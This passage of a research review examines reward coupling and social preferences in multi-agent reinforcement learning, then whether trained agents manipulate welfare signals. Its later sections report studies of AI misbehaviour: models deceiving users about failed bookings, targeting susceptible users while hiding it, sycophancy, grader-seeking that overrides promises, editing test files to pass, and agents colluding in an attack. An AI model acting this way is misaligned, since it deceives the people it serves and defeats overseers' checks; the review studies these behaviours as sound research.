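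These results quantify how strong the coupling has to be, which the older experiments left to trial and error. They also show that cooperation reveals little about motives. An agent in one of these agreements wants its partners to do well in the way a shareholder wants a company to do well, without being fond of them.

The scheme depends on enforceable agreements and on rewards that everyone values equally. Even then, a rational agent won't always sign. If it already expects its opponent to give way, for instance, it has no reason to give up any reward to secure that. Making cooperation the best choice also doesn't ensure that the rewards are divided fairly.

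*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to longer games from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for groups of agents. Agents that exchanged rewards at the estimated limit learned to reach good outcomes for the group.

### Separating generosity from fairness

Adding rewards can leave one agent with all the work, and penalizing inequality can lead to fines and waste. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine the two ideas in one formula. They posted the paper only in July 2026, although it carries a conference reference from 2022. For two agents, the formula is

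(a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number a sets how selfish the agent is. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ make unequal outcomes worth less.

As the first section showed, no weighted sum can make an agent choose an even split of 4 and 4 over both 10 and 0 and 0 and 10. With the settings Wei and colleagues used in Cleanup, a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, an agent values the even split at 4, taking all 10 at about 0.02, and giving all 10 away at about 1.7, so it chooses to share. These settings also put more than twice as much weight on the other agent's reward as on the agent's own. Wei and colleagues also differ from Hughes and colleagues in applying the formula to each agent's future rewards rather than to a running total of past ones.

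Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a hard version of Cleanup where half of all attempts to clean fail. Both of the new agents learned to clean in nine runs out of ten, compared with two out of ten for inequity-averse pairs. Pairs trained on the average of their two rewards always split into one cleaner and one free rider. The new agents also had a higher combined reward, at 0.31 per step, compared with 0.18 for the pairs with averaged rewards and 0.14 for the inequity-averse pairs.

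When the two numbers were varied separately, more weight on the other's reward led to more cleaning. A lower ρ, meaning a stronger aversion to inequality, divided the rewards and the work more evenly but did not increase the amount of cleaning. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, had treated aversion to inequality as a source of cooperation.

The evidence is narrow because most of the experiments used only two agents with the same preferences, and the comparison in Harvest used a single random seed. Wei and colleagues note that their agents tend not to punish free riders, so a selfish newcomer might do well among them.

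### Cooperating without access to the other's reward

All these learning agents could read each other's rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed that access. During training, each agent receives the others' observations and actions but only its own reward. It learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then uses what it learned to estimate the others' rewards. An agent that has learned that eating an apple is worth 1 will credit another agent with 1 for eating one. This is similar to the swapped states of Bussmann and colleagues, but here the agent uses the estimates in the standard formulas for coupling and inequity aversion.

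In one of their games, five agents start in a locked room. The door opens only if at least three of them pull a lever at once. Each agent that pulls loses 1, and every agent waiting at the door then earns 10, so the best possible total is 17. Selfish learners got about 0, because pulling the lever benefits only the other agents. Inequity-averse agents reached 17, whether they estimated each other's rewards or could read the true ones.

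This is a better sign of care than a successful stag hunt, because the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode and never recovered the point each lost by doing so. But the sacrifice is small. When two others are already pulling, a third agent who pulls loses 1 point and brings 20 to the agents at the door, so a weight of 0.05 on each agent's reward is enough to justify it. Mohamed and colleagues were able to spread this loss across agents by having them keep a record of who had done well in past episodes, but the total reward then fell by about a quarter because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

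The other two games are versions of Cleanup (five agents) and Harvest (seven agents). The table gives the group's total reward per episode, with the poorest agent's reward in brackets.

| Type of agent | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
| Coupled to others' average, true rewards | 1,530 (0) | 657 (1) |
| Coupled to others' average, estimated rewards | 1,286 (83) | 416 (9) |
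| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 (96) | −1,935 (−771) |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards | 1,353 (252) | 271 (0) |

In Cleanup, agents coupled to the true average produced the most, but their poorest member earned nothing. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning while the others ate apples. All five had the same reward formula, so the cleaners were not designed to be more generous than the others. An apple counts equally in the formula whichever of the other agents eats it, and a group that settles into fixed roles has little reason to leave them.

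The inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Unlike the agents with true rewards, they credited each agent with the reward it could expect soon as well as what it had already earned. Without this estimate of future reward, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that has been cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents the true rewards and a strong guilt weight, the agents stopped eating altogether, as expected from how the rewards are smoothed.

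The result for inequity aversion in Harvest casts doubt on the older success with envy. The average total reward was negative, which only fines can cause, so these agents were punishing each other far more than they were harvesting. However, the runs varied so much that the margin of error is larger than the average. The experiment also differed from the earlier one, with seven agents instead of five and a different learning algorithm. Still, the result suggests that policing by envious agents can easily lead to agents punishing each other back and forth.

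Agents can end up with an even division without taking each other into account. Mohamed and colleagues included a control in Harvest that rescaled each agent's own reward and used no information about the others. Under this control, the agents earned 302 in total and the poorest earned 31, more than the poorest agent earned under any of the social formulas.

The new method partly answers the objection that coupling requires access to other agents' rewards, which nobody has in real life. The agents still need to know what the others observe. When each agent could see only the part of the map around it, the inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards earned nothing in Cleanup, because the component that had helped them now gave wrong estimates of the prospects of agents in unfamiliar places. Agents coupled to the estimated average kept cooperating. Errors in their estimates do less damage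 because the estimates adjust how strongly the agents learn from each action and never enter the reward.

Mohamed and colleagues also tried the method on agents that valued apples differently, making an apple worth 2 to two of the five agents in Cleanup. This made the estimates wrong, but it made little difference because even the agents that could read the true rewards didn't leave more apples for those who valued them more.

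## Does helping carry over to new partners and settings?

Most of the agents in these social dilemmas trained and played with the same partners in the same game, so their cooperation may depend on both. One test for robust care replaces the partner with a stranger, and another removes the familiar way of helping. Few experiments have cleanly run either test on coupled agents. Sanyal's corridor rescues failed under a heavier metabolic load, but the task may have become too hard.

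*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing whether helping carries over to new partners. The researchers suspected that agents trained only with others like themselves learn narrow habits, and that mixing agents that differ in their regard for others might make them more adaptable.

### Aiming for a ratio

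McKee and colleagues borrow a measure from social psychology called social value orientation (SVO), which describes how someone prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. They express each division as an angle:

reward angle = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

If an agent earns as much as the others do on average, the angle is 45°. If it earns nothing and they earn something, the angle is 90°. If it earns 4 and they average 1, the angle is about 14°. Each agent has a target angle, its SVO, and loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target:

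total reward = own reward − k × |target angle − reward angle|

The paper writes k as w, but k sets the strength of the penalty and is not a coupling weight. The formula uses rewards smoothed over time, as in Hughes and colleagues' work. Agents with a target of 0° count as individualistic, those at 45° as prosocial and those at 90° as altruistic.

The angle depends only on a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well anyone is doing. If everyone's reward rises from 1 to 10, the angle stays at 45°. An agent can also reach its target by taking less for itself without giving the others anything. Suppose an altruist and four other agents have 1 unit each. If the altruist gives its unit to the others, they average 1.25 and the angle is 90°. If it throws the unit away, they still average 1 and the angle is also 90°, so the formula rewards both equally. An agent with a target of 45° has slightly more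 reason to give. If it has 3 units and the four others average 1, it can reach its target by discarding 2 units or giving away 1.6, and giving leaves it with more.

An individualistic agent's penalty grows when others earn any reward, so it has a mild incentive to keep them from earning any. An agent with a coupling weight of zero would be indifferent to what others earn. A prosocial agent loses reward whenever others earn more than it does, much like an envious agent.

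### Altruists who leave the apples to others

The experiment used populations of 30 agents. Each 1,000-step episode included five agents chosen at random, so an agent's partners varied between episodes but always came from its own population.

The two games were Cleanup, where an agent has to leave the orchard to clean the river, and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. A patch never grows back once an agent eats its last apple.

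In 12 populations per game, every agent had the same target angle, with four populations each at 0°, 45° and 90°. In the 80 mixed populations per game, agents' targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°, with 16 populations at each average. The table gives the average total reward once learning had settled, followed in brackets by an equality score, which is 0 if one agent gets everything and 1 if all get the same.

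| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 587.6 (0.90) | −9.9 (0.16) |
| All at 45° | 665.9 (0.97) | 1.1 (0.54) |
| All at 90° | 1,552.7 (0.29) | 563.8 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 (0.95) | 6.3 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 60° | 860.9 (0.91) | 318.5 (0.64) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 (0.76) | 1,938.5 (0.87) |

The uniform altruists earned far more reward than the other uniform populations but divided it very unequally. Their equality score of 0.29 in HarvestPatch is roughly what would result if 9 of the 30 agents split all the reward equally and the other 21 got nothing. Most altruists supported the group, while a smaller number specialized in collecting the reward.

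McKee and colleagues regard this as a variant of the "lazy agent" problem, in which one or more agents ignore the game's own reward and work only for the shared one. The name is confusing because the "lazy" agents here do the prosocial work and neglect only the collecting of apples.

Under the formula, altruists have a reason to divide into workers and eaters. Five altruists can't all reach their target of 90°, because each would need to have nothing while somebody else has something. If they share equally, each is 45° from its target, for a total of 225°. If one takes everything, it is 90° from its target and the other four are exactly on theirs, for a total of 90°. The next table shows this calculation for three targets.

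| Target of all five agents | Total distance if they share equally | Total distance if one takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0° | 225° |
| 75° | 150° | 135° |
| 90° | 225° | 90° |

Each agent learns for itself and none tries to minimize the total, so these numbers are only a rough guide to what a group will do. They do fit the results for uniform populations in HarvestPatch, where the 45° agents shared almost perfectly and the 90° agents didn't.

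The workers in such populations keep working however much the group changes from one episode to the next. This doesn't show care that extends to new partners, because the workers clean no matter who is present. An agent sometimes has to change what it does to keep benefiting others when its companions change. If 21 of 30 agents never ate, about one in seven random groups of five would contain no eaters, and the members' restraint would benefit nobody. A worker placed with four selfish agents would keep cleaning while they ate, and would be as easy to exploit as Hughes and colleagues' guilty agents.

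### What mixing the agents changed

In Cleanup, the mixed populations averaging 75° earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists and shared it much more evenly. In HarvestPatch, they also shared more evenly but earned about a quarter less. McKee and colleagues had chosen the penalty strength k that worked best for uniform altruists in each game, so the mixed populations' advantage in Cleanup didn't come from tuning k in their favour.

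It may not have come from the mixing either. The experiment had no uniform population at 75°, so the comparison changes the average target as well as the variety of targets. A 75° agent reaches its target when the others average about 3.7 times its own reward, so it can eat some apples, while the penalty pushes a 90° agent towards eating none. At 75°, the agents' total distance from their targets is also about the same whether five agents share equally or one takes everything, so a uniform 75° population would have less reason to divide into workers and eaters than a uniform 90° one.

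Mixed and unmixed populations shared only one average, 45°, and mixing made little difference there. Both earned almost nothing in Cleanup. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations earned about 100 more, but the standard deviation of their results was 236.

McKee and colleagues used the median return to estimate how general the agents' policies were. If a few specialists collect everything, the median agent gets very little, so a high median suggests that most agents can both support the group and feed themselves. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 for mixed populations and 4.2 for uniform ones. However, these figures pool populations with all targets, so the uniformly altruistic populations, with their specialists, are included only in the medians for uniform populations.

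Some mixed populations had a wider spread of targets than others, so comparing them isolates the effect of variety better. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread went with a slightly higher median when the average target was high. In Cleanup, where mixing seemed to help most, the spread had no significant effect on the median.

The median also comes from games among agents that trained together, so it doesn't measure how they would treat strangers. To test whether helping carries over, an experimenter would have to stop the learning and move agents into a population they had never met, or put an agent trained in Cleanup into HarvestPatch.

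McKee and colleagues examined individual behaviour in one successful mixed population per game, over 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets left more of the last apples unpicked and kept further from other agents, which stops a crowd from stripping a patch. In Cleanup, they removed more pollution and tended to leave for the river while they could still see apples. Overall, though, agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

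In these populations, an agent's reward formula predicts how much it will help. But in the Cleanup groups that Mohamed and colleagues studied, some agents became cleaners and others became eaters even though their formulas were identical. Mixing formulas may work partly because it sets in advance which agents are more willing to clean. This is useful for running a group, but it doesn't make any single agent's concern for others more robust.

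### Whether more varied training would help

A designer could train coupled agents with thousands of partners in hundreds of games. A habit such as pulling one particular lever would fail in most of them, so training would favour something more general. That could be wanting the partner to do well, or it could be wanting a high reward.

Several researchers have begun to describe this kind of competition mathematically. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. The equation splits the change in a trait's average level into selection, which arises because attempts with the trait earn more or less reward than attempts without it, and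 transmission, which arises because the trait itself changes during training.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems and tracked features of its internal activity. They held each feature's scores fixed, so only selection could change its average level. A feature's initial correlation with reward was related to whether it became more or less common, though the size of the change varied. A trait can therefore spread because it accompanies success, even if it doesn't cause that success.

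Even a small advantage in reward compounds over training. Suppose that in 1% of its attempts an agent thinks about what will score well, and that these attempts receive an average reward of 0.6, while the rest average 0.5. If each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the odds of the first kind grow by a factor of 1.2 per round. After about 25 rounds, half of all attempts will involve thinking about the score.

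*Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model of such training, suggests that variety makes this outcome more likely. In the model, an agent can succeed in each environment through skills specific to that environment or through reward-seeking, which means working out how to get a high reward and doing it. If all 100 rounds of training take place in a single environment, the specific skill gets 100 rounds of practice. If the designer spreads the same rounds evenly over 50 environments, each specific skill gets only two, but a way of thinking that carries over completely still gets 100.

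The model produces this result only if reward-seeking gives the agent an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. Its author warns against taking the details too seriously because the model assumes, among other things, that getting better at the task directly doesn't make reward-seeking more effective.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly suggests that a single goal that applies everywhere might win out because training reinforces it in more circumstances. It also suggests that a model may lose reasoning abilities it never needs during training. That argument concerns models that secretly pursue their own long-term goals, but it could also apply to care. If the welfare signal is accurate in every training environment, an agent never needs to distinguish the signal from welfare itself, so it may not learn to, or may lose the ability.

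Varied training could still produce care. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and isn't reward-seeking. Variety favours whatever is generally useful, but it can't separate two general motives that always earn the same reward. To separate them, the designer has to include environments where the signal doesn't match welfare, and score the agent correctly in those.

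For example, suppose that helping earns 4 in every environment, and that in one environment out of ten the agent can instead force the gauge and earn 5. An agent that always helps averages 4, and one that forces the gauge whenever it can averages 4.1, so training slowly favours forcing. If the designer detects the forced reading and gives it 0, the agent that forces the gauge averages 3.6 and training favours helping. But an agent that wants reward and knows the designer is checking will help in that environment too, so it will average 4 and have the same training record as an agent that cares. *Physics of RL* accepts, in replies to readers, that a reward-seeker may behave just as its designers intended, and that in an unfamiliar setting it could behave very badly or perfectly well.

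Experiments with language models suggest that good conduct learned in varied conversations can carry over to new tests. OpenAI trained a model by reinforcement learning on realistic conversations about health, education, law and other fields, rewarding traits that included honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The model did better than one trained with the same amount of computing on most of the more than 50 separate benchmarks. However, the reward was for showing the right traits and didn't depend on how any person fared, so a model that had learned to work out what graders like might also score well.

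Reinforcement learning doesn't always increase reward-seeking either. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test in which they teach a model that its grader and another authority, such as its users or the law, favor different behavior, then check which one the model follows. When they tested versions of a model from different stages of training, later versions followed the grader more. vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, in a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, and did not find this effect. The models and their training differed, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the outcome depends on details the toy model leaves out.

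### How uneven apparent care can be

Language models deal with a much wider range of partners and situations than agents in apple orchards do. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo compared five language models in seven settings. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others for their own sake. In each setting, one model could help another, the recipient, and all five models took both roles.

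These results show how much apparent care can vary in capable systems, but they can't establish what reward coupling causes, because none of the models was trained with it. The table covers the four main settings.

| The model's role | The recipient's situation | Form of help | Most often | Least often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | A reviewer insults its work | Comforting it | Claude | Grok |
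| Peer | It is struggling with a proof | Comforting or praising it | Kimi | Grok |
| Coworker | It can't run its jobs on a shared computer | Giving up one's own queued jobs | Grok | Claude, Kimi and Gemini, close together |
| Researcher | It is the subject of a potentially distressing experiment | Raising concerns or adding protections | Claude | Gemini |

Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most regard on average, but a model's regard could differ greatly from one role to another. Grok 4.3 almost never comforted anyone, yet it was the most willing to give up its own jobs. Gemini 3.1 Pro offered practical help to a struggling peer most often, in 29% of sessions, but it showed almost no concern for the subjects of its own experiments. Someone who had seen a model in only one role could easily misjudge how it would behave in another.

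Offering comfort also requires little sacrifice. Giving up queued jobs requires more, because the model then risks missing its own deadline, and Claude did this less often than Grok or GPT-5.5. Claude was also generally more considerate when helping took less away from its own work. In the manager setting, the models could have filed a complaint about the abusive reviewer, which might have dealt with the cause of the trouble, but none did so in more than 10% of trials.

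Claude, Gemini and GPT, taken together, comforted the recipient in 43% of manager cases and 14% of peer cases. This may be because a manager, unlike a peer, has some responsibility for the recipient. But one recipient was facing insults and the other a hard proof, so the difference in role may not explain the whole gap. Kimi K3 gave support about equally often in both kinds of case.

The experiments on recipients' identity come closer to a clean test of new partners, because the researchers varied the recipient model and told the helping model which one it was. Averaged over all settings, a model's rate of help differed by up to 13 percentage points between recipients from its own family and those from others. Within a single setting, the rate could differ by up to 75 points between recipients. Claude and Gemini favoured their own families, while Grok treated other Grok models worse than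 models from other families.

The reason for these preferences is unclear. A model might identify with its own family, or trust it more because it expects related models to reason as it does. Asking the models doesn't show which explanation is right. When the recipient was another Claude, Claude acknowledged a bias in 10% of cases, denied one in 3%, and usually didn't mention the recipient's identity.

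The stated purpose of the work also affected how often models added protections. Models writing experiments in which the subject model could not succeed added protections 3% of the time when the aim was to measure cheating, 33% when it was to measure emotional instability, and 43% when the user was just curious to watch the subject spiral. More generally, protections were more common when the user described the work as research on AI welfare than when the user called it safety research or gave no reason.

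All these figures measure behaviour that looks like care. A model that adds protections to an experiment might be concerned for the subject, or it might simply be avoiding anything that resembles harm. It is also uncertain whether the recipients have any welfare to protect.

Helping can also carry over to settings where it is unwanted. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the independent evaluator METR found that they had joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers". Some gave up their own task scores to test techniques for the others. Cassel and colleagues point out that the agents may have regarded the whole group as themselves, in which case they were not sacrificing anything for others. Whatever their motive, they helped one another in a setting their developers had not intended, and this did not benefit the people whose systems they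 attacked.

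## Do trained agents manipulate the signal?

An agent that helps strangers in unfamiliar settings may still be helping only because doing so raises the welfare signal. Testing this requires giving the agent a way to raise the signal without helping, which most multi-agent experiments don't do. Agents in Cleanup can raise each other's rewards only by making apples grow and leaving some uneaten, and Yoshida and Man's possessor can't alter the reading of its partner's energy. These agents didn't fake the signal, but the experiments gave them no way to do so.

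The closest tests involve language models trained on people's approval. Approval is a rough signal of people's welfare, and a model can change it just through what it writes.

### A person whose preferences can change

Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes a fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the paper, θ is a person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, and an AI's actions can change θ as well as the world.

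People also change without any AI, so Carroll and colleagues need something to compare against. They use the course that θ would take if the AI always did nothing. Since chance plays a part, this is a probability for each possible sequence of cognitive states. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities. The AI's objective creates an incentive to influence the person if every optimal policy does so:

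P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | do nothing), for every optimal policy π*

If even one optimal policy leaves the person's natural course alone, there is no incentive in this sense.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a believer, and doing nothing returns him to normal. Normally, Bob rates doing nothing at 10 and the theories at −100. As a believer, he rates doing nothing at −100 and the theories at 100. Suppose the AI maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, and Bob rates each action according to his state when the AI takes it.

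| Number of steps | Total if the AI always does nothing | Total if it always shows the theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy is to turn Bob into a believer and keep him that way. A coupled agent with nothing of its own at stake would have the same totals multiplied by w, so it would choose the same policy for any positive w.

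This is harder to deal with than an agent forcing a gauge to read "full", because Bob's later ratings are sincere. If he rates each action only after it has affected him, showing him the theories scores higher even over a single step, 100 to 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this timing to standard training of language models on human feedback, where people judge a reply after reading it.

Making the AI more short-sighted would protect Bob if he rated each action beforehand, but it doesn't reliably help. A short-sighted recommender will serve clickbait because it pleases users now, even though it disillusions them later. A recommender that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid clickbait.

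We also can't tell from the ratings whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same ratings for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which she dislikes at first but welcomes once she has more energy. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to what happened to Bob, but no objective that uses only these ratings can treat the two cases differently. The researchers compare eight objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious lets the AI act only if no version of the person would rather it had done nothing, so the AI would leave both Bob and Diana alone.

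### Training a model on simulated approval

All of this concerns optimal policies, which a real training run might never find. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a small language model would learn to manipulate its feedback. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more conversations like those with especially good ratings and fewer like those with especially bad ones.

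They used four kinds of conversation, each only one or two exchanges long.

| Conversation | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To report a false success, to discourage the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened |
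| Advice about a risky first step, such as smoking | Having taken the step, which the simulation made pleasant in the short term | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model almost never did these things, except in some of the advice conversations. It learned them within a few rounds, although training relied only on random variation in its replies to discover what users would reward. The researchers found similar changes in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

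The booking conversations are the most similar to the gauge and the button. The user is satisfied despite having no ticket, because only the model can see that the tool failed.

In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues also made most users sensible, so that only some, whom they called "gameable", would reward encouragement of a harmful wish. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently wins the most approval. If gameable users approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of good advice, then advising everyone well pleases 98% of users, while encouraging the gameable users and advising the rest well pleases all of them.

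This makes the behaviour hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, the models trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model. Reading the models' private reasoning didn't help either. When Williams and colleagues gave one model a hidden scratchpad, it almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being.

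The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, making up as much as three quarters of it. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. In the other, a second language model filtered out conversations it judged harmful before the first model trained on them. This often helped, but the first model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking conversations, it stopped reporting false successes and instead learned to talk users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch.

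### Approval from real users

Something similar happened in April 2025 with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI released an update to the underlying model, GPT-4o, on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

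OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." An added reward can reduce the main signal's influence even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 lower than an honest one on the main signal and 2 higher on user ratings. The honest reply gets the higher total reward if the ratings are added with a weight of 0.4, but the flattering reply does at a weight of 0.6.

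The usual tests missed the problem here too. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that neither the standard evaluations nor small user trials raised any warning, and that OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreeableness. Some expert testers had complained about the model's style, but the company released the update because the other results were good.

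This episode partly answers the objection that simulated users aren't people, since real users' approval apparently pushed a model in the same direction. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, and it thought ChatGPT's memory feature made the effect stronger, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from the ratings. The model also flattered users fairly indiscriminately, which helped people notice it, and a model that flattered only the most susceptible 2% might have lasted longer.

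Later work suggests that a caring manner can make a model serve people less well. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) estimates that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief. The training rewarded a tone, so these errors needn't come from pursuing approval. *Position* (2026), which calls for models that serve users' well-being, argues that when raters reward affirmation, a model learns to equate supporting someone with agreeing with them. It cites reports of users who became frightened by their own delusions while the assistant kept confirming those delusions.

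### Siding with the grader

These cases show models doing what earns approval, but they don't show whether the models represent approval as a goal. A model might have learned to flatter without any notion of who was scoring it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) designed the Apollo Research and OpenAI test from the previous section to distinguish such a habit from the pursuit of approval. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automatic process that scores its work.

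Simply telling a model what the grader wants doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a test. One model sided with users over the stated grader because it reasoned that the real graders would reward that. So Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training. They produced thousands of synthetic articles, memos and manuals in which, for example, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is then

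grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of the same style when the other party prefers it

The swap matters because in early trials the researchers taught models about only one party's preference, and the models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. When the two parties' preferences are opposed, a model can't satisfy both.

They applied the method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The choices were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, and the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average over 14 coding tests, the model shifted towards the grader in later stages, whichever of the three it was compared with. The balance between the other parties changed much less when the grader wasn't involved, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to authority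 in general.

Another experiment tested the model's honesty by making it promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Anyone who tested it only under that condition would have concluded that training had improved its character.

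*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, gives a small example of a late model putting a grader ahead of the user. When the user asks for a random odd number but a stray block of data suggests that a grader rewards even ones, the model answers 4.

The method passed a reasonable check on two models that Redwood Research had separately trained on coding tasks they could cheat on. This training raised the average grader gap on short programming tasks from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The difference matches Redwood's earlier judgment that Kimi K2.5 had taken to cheating less strongly.

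The main result comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the trend was weaker on some tests than on others. The o3 run also rewarded technical success rather than anyone's welfare. Still, this is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can shift a model's attention from the people it works for to the process that scores it. It fits van der Weij and colleagues' account of how such traits spread.

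### Agents that can pay each other

In some multi-agent research, agents can change each other's rewards directly. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) lets each agent send rewards to the others. The recipient learns from the sum of its game reward and the rewards other agents send it. The sender tracks how the rewards it sends change the recipient's behaviour, and adjusts them to increase its own game reward minus a penalty for sending them.

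Letting agents reward each other can work very well. In a two-agent version of the locked-room game, one agent has to pull a lever and lose 1 point of reward so that the other can leave and earn 10. Ordinary learners failed to learn this, but agents that could give each other reward came close to the best possible total of 9. One learned to pull the lever, and the other learned to reward it for doing so.

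An agent can also use the same ability to exploit its partner. In the prisoner's dilemma used by Yang, Li and colleagues, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. When the researchers paired an agent that could give rewards with an ordinary learner, the first agent learned to defect while rewarding its partner for cooperating. A reward of slightly more than 1 is enough, because it raises the partner's total for cooperating from −3, the worst payoff in the game, to just above the −2 it would get by defecting.

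Whether the partner is worse off depends on whether it can spend the payment, as it could a wage. In the simulation, the payment is only a number added to the reward that the partner learns from, so the payer has raised the partner's reward without improving the partner's situation in the game.

The paying agents weren't coupled, but a coupled agent might pay its partner just to raise its own reward. Suppose it puts a weight of 0.5 on its partner's total reward, including payments, and is charged 0.1 for each unit it pays. Each unit then gains it 0.4, whatever the partner does and however badly the partner is faring. Coupling to the partner's raw reward, which excludes payments, would prevent this.

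Yang, Li and colleagues left open how to stop an agent from misusing payments to exploit others. *PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) later showed in simulated robots that false incentives can steer a group of learners. When one robot sent rewards unrelated to the others' behavior, the others stopped learning to cooperate and the group mostly failed at its task. A learner can't tell which actions are useful if they all seem equally well rewarded. But the researchers programmed the false payments, so the experiment shows that learners are vulnerable to this manipulation but doesn't show that an agent would discover it.

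### How well approval stands in for need

Approval is a poorer welfare signal than a direct reading of need because it depends on what people know and often comes before the consequences. Checking whether the traveller had a ticket would have exposed the false booking at once, and measuring blood alcohol would expose bad advice about drinking. A coupled agent with access to its partner's true energy couldn't raise its reward merely by convincing the partner that it had helped, so the results from language models probably overstate how often such an agent would mislead its partner.

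But a more accurate signal doesn't help if the agent can alter it. Automated tests scored the programs that Redwood's two cheating models wrote. These tests were a far more exact signal than a person's thumbs-up, but the models learned to pass by editing the files that contained the tests. This is the clearest case here of trained agents altering the measurement itself.

The simulated users are a weaker point, because Williams and colleagues decided what these users would approve of and chose situations where they expected trouble. They concede that their advice conversations are unrealistic, since the harmful step always has pleasant results at first. They argue that even a few susceptible people would be enough for manipulation to emerge, which the 2% result supports. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which language models learned to mislead human evaluators about factual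 and programming questions. Those models had no information about individual evaluators, so they couldn't tailor their deception to each one as they could with a user.

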